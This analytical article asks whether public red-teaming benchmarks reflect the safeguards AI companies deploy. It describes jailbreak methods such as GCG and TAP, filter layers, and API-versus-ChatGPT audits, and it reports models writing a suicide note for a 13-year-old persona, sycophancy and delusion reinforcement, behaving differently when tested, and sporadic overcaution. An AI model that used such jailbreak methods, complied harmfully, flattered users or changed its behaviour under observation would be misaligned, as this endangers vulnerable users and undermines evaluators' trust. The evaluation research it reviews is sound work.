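# Whether public red-teaming benchmarks can reveal the safeguards AI companies deploy, given that the companies also test in private

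## What a red-teaming benchmark measures and what a company deploys

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. With AI models, this mostly means trying to get harmful help from them, such as a phishing email or working malware. AI companies try to prevent such help with safeguards, which include both training a model to refuse and suspending the accounts of people who misuse it. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies publish red-teaming benchmarks, which put the same harmful requests to many models and count how often each model complies. The resulting rankings can be mistaken for ratings of the companies' safeguards.

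Most red-teaming benchmarks test a model, but the public uses a deployed system, which includes the model and the instructions, filters, routing and account checks around it. Companies also run their own tests and publish only some of the results. How much an outsider can learn about the safeguards from public scores depends on what the benchmarks measure and how closely that matches the system customers use.

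### How a benchmark produces a number

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test, often with a numerical result, for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A human red team can study one system and change its approach as it learns what works. A red-teaming benchmark leaves out most of that flexibility so that different models face the same test.

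*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested models that are now long out of date, but its procedure is still a fair guide to how such benchmarks produce their scores. It starts with a list of 510 harmful requests, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image, which the team wrote drawing on a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. One is a request for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types.

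The tester may then apply an attack such as a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or arranging a request that gets past safeguards. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats a jailbreak as the transformation of a request that the model would normally refuse into a different prompt with the same aim. HarmBench has 16 methods for text. One pastes the request into role-play templates that circulated online. Another, GCG, adds a string of apparent gibberish that an algorithm has tuned to make a compliant answer more likely. A third, TAP, uses a second language model to write and rewrite the request. The list also includes "Direct Request", which submits the request without an attack.

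The prompt goes to the target, and a judge labels the answer. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is usually another language model. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 as a judge, and it agreed with human labels about 93% of the time. Their rule counts an answer as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the request described, so a keylogger that does not run still counts. They wanted to separate a model's willingness to help from its competence.

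The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that obtain the harmful help:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the N prompts meant to elicit it, and f(xᵢ) is the target's answer to prompt xᵢ. The judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Small choices in this procedure change the result. Earlier papers used cruder judges that searched the answer for set phrases, and Mazeika and colleagues found that, with those judges, changing the length of the answer alone could shift the success rate by up to 30%. Judges have since improved, but *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that existing ones still systematically overestimate success, because elaborate jailbreaks often produce text that is harmful but no longer matches what the attacker wanted.

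### One name, different measurements

A HarmBench score may not come from this procedure. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM Safety, a leaderboard made up of five existing benchmarks, including HarmBench (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*). AIMS's *HarmBench* page, a catalogue entry from a Stanford laboratory, explains that on HELM each request goes to the model directly, with no attack around it, and a different judge grades the answer. In the first version, the grade was the average from two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on a scale where 1 is safest. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on the answers of one weakly safeguarded model, but it graded only 73% of them, largely because it refused to grade harmful text.

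Leaving out the attack makes a large difference to the score. Kaiyom and colleagues reran nine models with one attack added, using GCG prompts tuned on other models, and scores were 25.9% worse on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.981 to 0.879, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.898 to 0.602, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more than half its score. In the original paper, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo complied with 7.0% of the standard requests when testers made them directly, 1.5% when they used the circulated templates, and 81.9% when they used prompts from TAP. The templates did worse than direct requests, presumably because OpenAI had already trained against them. A HarmBench result for GPT-4 Turbo can therefore be very good or very bad, depending on the attack used.

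The same caution applies to more recent figures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, lists HELM's HarmBench scores as of November 2025 in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025): 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 for Grok-4. These scores are for harmful requests written in plain words. Grok-4 still averaged 0.84 across the five HELM tests because it did well on the other four.

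Like HarmBench, Anthropic's red-team collection changed when it was added to HELM. It began as a record of people attacking the company's models live, but HELM replays the old transcripts as a fixed list, according to AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page. Researchers also combine parts from different benchmarks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, takes its 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and its judge from HarmBench. This is fine within a single study, but it makes numbers from separate studies hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support published conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger, because the success rates behind them measure different things or measure them badly.

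### A request on its way through a deployed system

Suppose someone opens a company's chat app and types a request for a phishing email. The company may first check the account, for example to see whether the person has logged in or has permission to use a restricted model. The app then puts a system prompt in front of the message. This prompt contains standing instructions from the company or a developer, which can include rules about what to decline. An input filter, which is a separate program and often a trained classifier, can then block the message or send it to another model. If the message gets through, the model's own training may lead it to refuse. If the model complies, an output filter can still withhold the answer. Later, automated monitors or staff may review the account's activity, and the company may suspend the account.

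Not every product has all of these layers. Bengio and colleagues describe the general approach as defence in depth, which combines layers that each have known weaknesses in the hope that an attack that gets past one will fail at another.

People can usually reach the same model by several routes, or surfaces. They can use the company's chat app or send requests through its API, a programming interface for developers. A cloud host may also offer the model. Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run. The route a tester chooses determines which layers of safeguards the test can reach.

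| Layer | Test through the API | Test in the chat app | Test of downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Developer's account | Consumer's account | None |
| System prompt | The tester's own, or none | The company's, usually hidden | The tester's own, or none |
| Input filter | Depends on the company | Yes, if the company runs one | None, unless the tester adds one |
| Model | Yes, often a named version | Yes, whichever version the app serves | Yes, a fixed copy |
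| Output filter | Depends on the company | Yes, if the company runs one | None, unless the tester adds one |
| Later review and suspension | Only if the test lasts long enough | Only if the test lasts long enough | None |

The API column causes the most confusion because an API test can reach the model alone at one company and the model plus its filters at another. In early 2024, to the best of Mazeika and colleagues' knowledge, OpenAI's API had no filters, while the APIs for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had filters that testers could not switch off. Their results therefore compare OpenAI models without filters to Claude and Gemini models with them. The TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo 81.9% of the time never worked on Claude 2. Claude's training, its filters, and the team's use of GPT-4 to develop the prompts may each explain part of that gap, but an outsider cannot tell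 how much.

Mazeika and colleagues concentrated on models because a standard set of attacks suits a model better than a filter. A fair test of a filter needs attacks adapted to that particular filter. Without them, it is hard to know whether the filter is strong or whether nobody has tried properly to get past it. The reasoning is sound, but it leaves filters, which companies rely on heavily, out of the main comparison.

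### What companies test in private

A private evaluation is a test run by a company, or by a tester it admits, whose prompts, setup or results are not fully public. Such tests can isolate layers of safeguards that outsiders cannot, for example by switching a filter off and on, but they are hard to check. Kaiyom and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research had tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, but the wider research community could not corroborate the results. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published findings on five models without naming them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring.

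There are legitimate reasons to keep red-teaming prompts secret. A prompt that defeats a safeguard can also help people misuse the model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) noted that researchers hesitate to release working jailbreaks for this reason, but it released its own collection, partly because developers can train on it to build better defences. If a developer trains on public test items, on purpose or because they turn up in web data, a good score is little evidence of how the model handles requests it has not met before. HarmBench reserves 410 of its 510 behaviours for final testing and forbids developers to tune on them, but the items are public, so the rule depends on good faith and protects the test less than secrecy would.

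Commercial interest must play a part too. A company that has spent heavily on its filters would rather not show rivals how they work, and a poor result can put off customers. Outsiders can rarely tell which of these motives explains a particular gap in what a company has published.

### From a public score to today's safeguards

Anyone who wants to use a public score as evidence about the safeguards a company has in place now must make four inferences:

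1. From the test items to the model: a few hundred requests, with or without attacks, have to stand for what a determined person would try.
2. From the model to the configured system: the result has to hold once the company adds its system prompt, filters and account checks.
3. From one surface to another: a result from the API, say, has to carry over to the chat app, where the layers may differ.
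4. From the test date to today: the company must not have changed anything important since, and companies sometimes make such changes without announcing them.

A careful benchmark can help with the first inference but can do very little about the last. Chao and colleagues listed changing commercial APIs among the reasons many jailbreak studies are impossible to reproduce.

A benchmark score can misstate the protection in a deployed product in either direction. It understates protection when the test leaves out the filters that the company deploys. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave unusually direct evidence of this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where it tested the same model with and without the "risk control system" that surrounds its online service. Under jailbreak attacks, the model alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. With the control system, the figure was 4.3%, though the service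 also rejected 87.3% of the prompts. The first figure reflects the risk for people who download the weights and run them without a similar control system, and the second is closer to the risk for users of DeepSeek's own service.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern more widely in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They ran jailbreaks against models with input and output filters, and at least one filter could detect nearly every technique. They concluded that earlier studies may have exaggerated how well these attacks work in practice. That is probably right for existing attacks used unchanged. It is weaker evidence about a given product, since a company may not run the filter that caught the attack, and a skilled attacker would adapt to the one it does run. Chao and colleagues note that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound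 on the worst case.

A score overstates protection when developers have trained on the items, or when the attacks are weak or familiar. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to resist the GCG attack. GCG succeeded on 90.5% of standard requests against Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without that training, and on none against theirs. TAP, an attack they had not used in the training, succeeded 83.0% of the time against Zephyr and 76.5% against the new model, a weakness that a benchmark using only GCG would have missed.

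The attacks in public tests may also be milder than those companies face. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws most of its 28 jailbreaks from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, whereas earlier work relied mainly on attacks from academic papers. Some of these red-teamers worked through Anthropic's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, and some at government institutes. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which may also make test results less representative of deployment.

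These errors may not cancel out, and their size may differ between companies. A company with a compliant model and strong filters can score badly even though its customers get very little harmful help. Another company could get an excellent score by training its model on the public items, even if it has no other safeguards.

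## OpenAI's models tested through the API and in ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that researches online harms and lobbies for regulation, disagreed publicly about whether a test through the API was evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. CCDH had compared GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August, with the older GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that CCDH sent each model 120 prompts on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

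The news site Futurism gave examples. GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note to the user's parents, while GPT-5 wrote one. When asked for the most common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to get help, while GPT-5 listed six. CCDH blamed safe-completion, a training approach OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. It teaches the model to give the most helpful answer it can within safety limits, whereas earlier training relied more on outright refusal.

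Futurism also reported OpenAI's reply that CCDH had used the API, which lacks ChatGPT's extra safeguards, and had run the test before an update in early October. If both points are correct, CCDH did not test the version of ChatGPT that teenagers were using when the results came out.

Later accounts dropped the distinction between the API and ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), a summary of CCDH's statement, reports that GPT-5 gives more harmful responses "when integrated into ChatGPT". CCDH spoke to European internet-safety workers in May 2026, and the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026) still give 43% and 53% as results for ChatGPT. CCDH said at the meeting that it would also test GPT-6.

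### What 63 against 52 can support

Suppose the two sets of answers are independent samples. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by the size of difference that chance tends to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ is 63/120, or 0.525, p₂ is 52/120, or 0.433, and the pooled rate p is 115/240, or 0.479. The numerator is 0.092 and the denominator is 0.0645, so z is about 1.4, below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. If the two models were equally likely to give harmful answers, a gap at least this large would occur about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it. CCDH would have needed roughly 460 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

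This calculation wastes information, because both models received the same prompts. A paired test such as McNemar's sets aside the prompts on which the models behaved alike and looks only at those on which they differed. Let b be the number of prompts where only GPT-5 gave a harmful answer, and c the number where only GPT-4o did. Then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The published totals fix b − c at 11 but don't determine b + c, the number of prompts on which the models differed. If they differed on 61, about as many as expected from two unrelated models with these rates, z is again 1.4. If they differed on 31, z is just under 2, which passes the threshold. The exact form of the test, which suits small counts better, would pass only if they differed on 25 or fewer. Two models from the same company probably fail on many of the same prompts, so a paired test could well give a stronger result than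 1.4. That test requires the outcome for every prompt, including those where GPT-4o did worse, but GPT-4o did better in all the examples in the press.

The choice of prompts probably affects the results more than random variation between answers to the same prompt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a larger API test of GPT-4o from July 2025, in which researchers sent 60 prompts 20 times each and labelled 638 of the 1,200 answers (53%) harmful. Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful answer, and those did so 89% of the time on average. Because the outcome depended so much on the prompt, the 1,200 answers give little more information than 60 would about how the model would answer a teenager's next question. The margin of error on the 53% is about 3 points if one counts answers, and at least 11 if one counts prompts.

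That earlier test also casts doubt on the October comparison. In July, 53% of GPT-4o's answers were harmful, but the figure was 43% when CCDH compared it with GPT-5 in October, even though Better Internet for Kids records that CCDH used the same questions. GPT-4o offered some kind of follow-up in 297 of its 638 harmful answers in July. Those alone made up about a quarter of all 1,200 answers, whereas in October it offered follow-ups in only 9% of answers. Something besides the switch to GPT-5 therefore changed CCDH's results by as much as the headline difference between the models. It could have been a different version of GPT-4o, a change in the prompts or a stricter labelling rule.

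The two models' follow-up rates, 99% and 9%, differ by far too much to be chance. But an offer to continue is partly conversational style, and its harm depends on what the model offers to do.

### Testing OpenAI's reply

CCDH had some evidence of how the API and ChatGPT differ before the dispute began. For *Fake Friend*, its researchers also entered the 60 prompts in ChatGPT itself, using three free accounts with a stated age of 13. They got harmful answers to 45 of the prompts (75%) there, compared with 36 (60%) through the API, even though they tried each prompt 20 times through the API. One would expect the opposite result if ChatGPT's extra safeguards made a large difference on these subjects.

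However, the comparison is rough. In ChatGPT, the researchers held conversations of up to two hours and followed up on the model's suggestions. When it refused, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation. Through the API, they sent each prompt with no prior conversation. CCDH tried to test the same model in both by calling "chatgpt-4o-latest", and suggested that hidden instructions in ChatGPT might make the model more compliant. A simpler explanation is that persistence makes the model more likely to comply, and the researchers persisted only in the ChatGPT test.

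The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 16 September 2025, using an account for Mimi, an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The researchers kept all the default settings except the one that lets OpenAI train on the chats, and they again sometimes said the material was for a presentation. ChatGPT wrote a goodbye note from Mimi to her parents, which it called fictional and educational, and set out a 500-calorie diet over five days, which it warned was unsafe. CCDH sent the 20 most harmful answers to OpenAI through its reporting form for EU users and got one reply in two weeks.

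So even with ChatGPT's safeguards, GPT-5 gave a user who said they were 13 the kind of answer that CCDH also got through the API. This weakens OpenAI's objection but doesn't refute it, because CCDH selected the worst answers from two conversations and didn't measure how often ChatGPT gives them. The trial could have looked the same if ChatGPT were half as likely as the API to produce such answers.

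The September trial also came before the October update, so it has no bearing on whether the update helped. For that the most direct evidence is OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August with the one that the company deployed on 3 October. Automated graders measured how often each version's answers stayed within OpenAI's content policies:

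| Category | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The self-harm categories are the closest to CCDH's prompts, and failures there fell by a little under half, from 12.6% to 6.7% for intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% for instructions. The larger gains were in areas that CCDH had not set out to test. The addendum has no category for eating disorders, the subject of a third of the prompts in *Fake Friend*.

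These figures support OpenAI's claim that the update mattered. They also show that, by OpenAI's own standards, the August model failed fairly often on self-harm. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a test set also leaves more room for improvement than a random sample of conversations would. In a companion post, OpenAI adds that conversations about psychosis or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported numbers.

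As evidence about ChatGPT, the addendum has much the same weakness that OpenAI saw in CCDH's test. It compares two versions of a model and does not mention the filters or account checks around it, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much protection those add.

CCDH and OpenAI also count different things as failures. *Fake Friend* labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, and recorded warnings separately. OpenAI's graders check whether an answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and might pass a fictional note surrounded by warnings. Safe-completion training is likely to produce many such answers, so GPT-5's score probably depends more on the labelling rule than the score of a model that simply refuses does.

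OpenAI was probably right that the October version would have done better on CCDH's prompts, but its addendum contains no evidence that ChatGPT was safer than the API on the same day.

### Long conversations on both routes

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and ChatGPT much more closely. Each conversation began with one of 14 prompts about conspiracies, pseudo-science and symptoms of mania or psychosis, and another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages by hand into ChatGPT, using paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. The API tests used "chatgpt-4o-latest" and "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI's documentation presents as the counterparts of the models in ChatGPT. Testing two models through both the API and ChatGPT produced 56 conversations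 and 1,120 answers.

Two research assistants graded every answer, and GPT-5 graded it separately. They looked for four good behaviours, including pushback and referral to outside help, and four bad ones: sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The main measure is the total strength per turn, averaged over the conversations.

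GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. This is what we would expect from OpenAI's reply to CCDH. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, with somewhat more bad behaviour and less good behaviour in ChatGPT than through the API. A tester who discounted GPT-5's bad API results because of the GPT-4o findings would have underestimated its bad behaviour in ChatGPT.

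Whether the models are tested through the API or in ChatGPT also affects how they compare. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5, so CCDH's finding that the newer model was worse did not hold in these conversations. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The two models referred users to help about equally often in ChatGPT, but a test that sends one prompt at a time would miss a difference in timing: GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on.

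Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5's behaviour through the API had changed. Samuel Paech, one of the team, had tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" on the same 14 prompts in mid-August for his own benchmark, SpiralBench, and it showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. When the team tested it again in early October, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor. GPT-5 graded the responses both times. GPT-4o's results barely changed.

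OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, and the most likely explanation is that the update reached the API under the same name. If so, the test results are better evidence for OpenAI's argument about timing than the addendum is, because outsiders ran the tests. They also make the GPT-5 comparison harder to interpret, because when a model can change this much in under two months, an update between two tests can be mistaken for a difference between ChatGPT and the API.

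Kirgis and colleagues call safety benchmarking "practically for naught" when companies can change a product overnight. That seems too strong, since GPT-4o was stable in the same check. But the reversal does mean that an August score for GPT-5 can't be used as evidence about GPT-5 in October.

The study had only 14 conversations in each condition. The two human graders agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours and 0.52 on the overall good and bad scores. The main results held whichever grader the team used. A simulated user may not behave like a distressed person, who might also talk for hours with the app's memory on. The twofold difference for GPT-4o is probably real, but the smaller difference for GPT-5 is suggestive at best.

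One possible cause of the differences is a router in ChatGPT that moves particularly sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. Kirgis and colleagues note that researchers cannot test this at scale through the API.

### What web search does to safety scores

ChatGPT can search the web while it answers, but many benchmarks test models without search. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of search from the effect of using ChatGPT instead of the API. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, which was then the default for people using ChatGPT without logging in, through both the API and ChatGPT, with search on and off in each. They asked each of 401 multiple-choice questions three times in each of these four conditions, collecting 4,812 answers within a single week.

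The questions came from two public benchmarks. BBQ describes a situation involving, say, an old person and a young one, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype when the text does not settle the answer. SafetyBench asks questions about safety, such as whether a passage is discriminatory. The scores are the share of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Search | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
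| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every case, but by very different amounts. On SafetyBench, accuracy fell 7.9 points through the API and only 1.5 in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT went from slightly behind the API to clearly ahead of it, a statistically significant reversal. On BBQ, the API stayed slightly ahead, by a margin that could be due to chance. Encarnación and colleagues do not establish why search lowers accuracy, but they cite other work suggesting that models are bad at judging when they need to search.

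Whether an API score overstates or understates ChatGPT's accuracy depends on whether the tester turns search on in the API. A tester who uses the API without search and applies the score to ChatGPT with search on would overstate ChatGPT's accuracy by 6.0 points on BBQ and 4.1 points on SafetyBench. With search on in both, the tester would instead understate ChatGPT's accuracy on SafetyBench by 3.8 points.

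Some of the variation is ordinary randomness. Depending on the condition, between 6% and 21% of the questions received different answers across three identical runs. Encarnación and colleagues therefore compared ChatGPT with the API, and found that answers differed modestly more often between the two than between repeated runs of either one. On BBQ without search, for example, two API runs differed on 8.9% of questions, two ChatGPT runs on 10.0%, and an API run and a ChatGPT run on 13.0%.

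The model refused to answer only six times in the study, always on BBQ with search off. The six refusals came from four questions, three of which the model refused in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is "functionally useless" if a user can get past it just by asking again. That may be true of a guardrail against dangerous help, but six refusals of harmless multiple-choice questions are poor evidence for it and look more like occasional overcaution.

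SafetyBench measures whether a model recognises the safe answer, so a model could get every question right and still write malware for anyone who asked. Both benchmarks are public, and GPT-5.3 may have seen some of the questions in training. The study is good evidence that search and route affect safety-related scores, but only indirect evidence about safeguards against misuse.

### The same model and benchmark, with opposite results

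*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits. Between March and May 2026, the researchers compared seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks, running each question five times. Six of the benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning. The other three are BBQ, AITA and a test of factual reliability. AITA gives the model accounts of personal quarrels, each in its original form and with the moral roles reversed. A model that sides with the narrator both times counts as sycophantic.

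To address the timing problem in the earlier work, their software prepared each question on every route, waited until all sessions were ready, and then submitted the copies within seconds of one another. The team used a fresh browser session for each question, with personalisation off. They switched off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for search, so they added an instruction not to use it.

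Scores were 3.4 points higher on average through the API than in ChatGPT, and all seven systems did better overall through the API. The average difference was 2.4 points for GPT-5.3 Instant and 4.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is about as large as the typical difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 when both run through the API. Repeated answers were also more consistent through the API.

Subtracting the average difference of about three points from an API score is not a reliable way to estimate the chatbot score, because the difference varied across systems and benchmarks. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API score was higher in 52, the chatbot score was higher in seven, and the scores were equal in four. Forty-two of the differences were statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests, including two in which the chatbot scored higher. Both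 involved GPT-5.3 Instant, and one was on BBQ, where it scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% in ChatGPT.

Encarnación and colleagues had tested the same model on the same benchmark, under the same API name, and found ChatGPT 2.8 points behind the API with search off. The two teams therefore disagree about whether the API or ChatGPT does better, despite similar designs. Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, while Wang and colleagues had Enterprise accounts, and OpenAI may serve the two groups differently. The teams also drew different samples of about 200 questions and may have tested different versions of the model. Encarnación and colleagues' BBQ difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be partly noise. Even with these explanations, a tester who had only one of the two papers would not know how far to adjust a score.

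Testing through the API rather than the chatbot can also change how models rank. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average correlation between the API and chatbot rankings was only 0.52, and agreement was weakest where scores were close. This matters for CCDH's claim that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, which rested on a nine-point difference measured only through the API.

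Wang and colleagues could not confirm that a chatbot and its API counterpart ran the same model, because the companies do not disclose this. They also tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by changing the API's settings, but adding publicly circulated system prompts reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Most of the difference therefore comes from something other than the settings they could change.

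### Whether a tester could correct for the gap

A correction would be easy if ChatGPT were consistently safer than the API, or consistently less safe, by a similar amount. The results for OpenAI's models point both ways:

| Test | Model | Measure | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, 2025 | GPT-4o | Harmful answers on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | API, though only the ChatGPT test used persistence |
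| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o | Bad behaviour in delusional conversations | ChatGPT, by a wide margin |
| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-5 | Bad behaviour in delusional conversations | API, by a small margin |
| Encarnación and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant | SafetyBench, search off | API |
| Encarnación and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant | SafetyBench, search on | ChatGPT |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Instant | BBQ | ChatGPT |
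| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Thinking | BBQ | API |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Thinking | AITA | API, by 9.2 points |

Models score higher through the API more often than not, mostly because of the 2026 benchmarks, but exceptions are common enough that a fixed correction is unreliable. Subtracting Wang and colleagues' average gap of 3.4 points from GPT-5.3 Instant's API score on BBQ gives 88.1%, but the model scored 93.9% in ChatGPT, so the correction more than doubles the error. In other cases the correction barely helps. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on AITA in the chat app (44.2%) than through the API (72.6%).

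Comparisons of the API and ChatGPT provide the least evidence about harmful requests, which matter most for red-teaming. None of the three audits from 2026 used a benchmark of harmful requests; they measured delusional conversations, bias, sycophancy, knowledge and reasoning. CCDH asked for harmful help through both the API and ChatGPT, but used a different method for each. DeepSeek's own tests with and without its control system suggest that a filter that works on only one route could produce a gap much larger than a few points on requests like those in HarmBench.

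A tester can still measure the gap for a particular model and subject by running a sample of the same prompts through both the API and ChatGPT at the same time, with the account type and search settings that the intended users have. Graders would label the answers without knowing which route produced them. The tester could then run the remaining prompts through the API and use the sample to judge how far to trust the results. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours to limit the load on the companies' systems. At that rate, running CCDH's 120 prompts five times each in ChatGPT would take about 12 hours. The companies' terms of service may be a bigger obstacle, since they may forbid automated use of the chat apps, even for research.

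## How system prompts, filters and API settings change a model's score

A chat app and an API differ in several ways at once. Testers can more easily see what each part contributes if they keep the model the same and change only the configuration around it.

### Two Mistral models with and without moderation

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, offers a simple comparison of this kind. Version 1.0 launched in December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). It covers 12 hazards, such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation, and counts the answers that break its rules. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts in each language private for official tests and publishes another 12,000 for practice.

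The English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* list two models from the French company Mistral twice. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B both received a grade of Fair through the plain API and Good with output moderation added.

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain how the grades work. The top grade, Excellent, requires a system to break the rules in no more than 0.1% of its answers. The other four depend on how the system compares with a reference:

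S* = system's violation rate / reference violation rate

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two small, publicly downloadable models that do best on the benchmark and using the worse of their scores. A ratio to the reference of up to 0.5 earns Very Good, 0.5 to 1.5 Good, 1.5 to 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor.

These bands are wide, so a move from Fair to Good could mean that moderation removed almost none of the violating answers, if the ratio started at 1.5, or up to five-sixths of them, if it fell from just under 3 to just over 0.5. The moderated versions probably used Mistral's classifier, which sorts harmful text into nine categories. On Mistral's internal test set, it caught between 70% and 99% of harmful text, depending on the category. The Good grades fit the lower part of that range better, since a cut of more than five-sixths would have earned Very Good.

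The grader also wrongly flags many harmless answers, because it combines several language models that MLCommons tuned to miss as few harmful ones as possible. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade. If the moderation removed harmless answers that the grader would have flagged, some of the improvement in the score doesn't reflect safer answers.

Newer MLCommons releases don't show how much the moderation helped. The French edition of *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which considered models from as late as February 2025, grades Mistral Large "Very Good" with moderation but doesn't grade it without moderation. *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a draft, tests 39 systems with and without jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, 35 of them received a lower grade and none did better than "Good". But the draft focuses on downloadable models and doesn't name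 them, so it reveals little about the filters in any product.

AILuminate also does not count the harmless requests that a system blocks, so a system that blocked every message would receive a grade of Excellent.

### Known jailbreaks against six filters

Xin and colleagues measured both the benefit of filters and that drawback. Their study came out in December 2025 and appeared the following July in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. They merged existing benchmarks into 417 harmful prompts and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then ran ten known jailbreak methods against GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five small open-weight models, though not every method on every model. Six filters checked the prompts, and five of them also checked the answers.

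The table gives some of the results from Xin and colleagues. The second column is the share of attacks that GPT-4 judged to have produced a harmful answer with no filter. The other columns give the share of attacks in which the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. LlamaGuard is a classifier from Meta, and o3 is an OpenAI reasoning model that the team used as a filter.

| Attack and model | Harmful answer, no filter | Unflagged by OpenAI's moderation API | Unflagged by LlamaGuard | Unflagged by o3 |
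|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP on Mistral 7B | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
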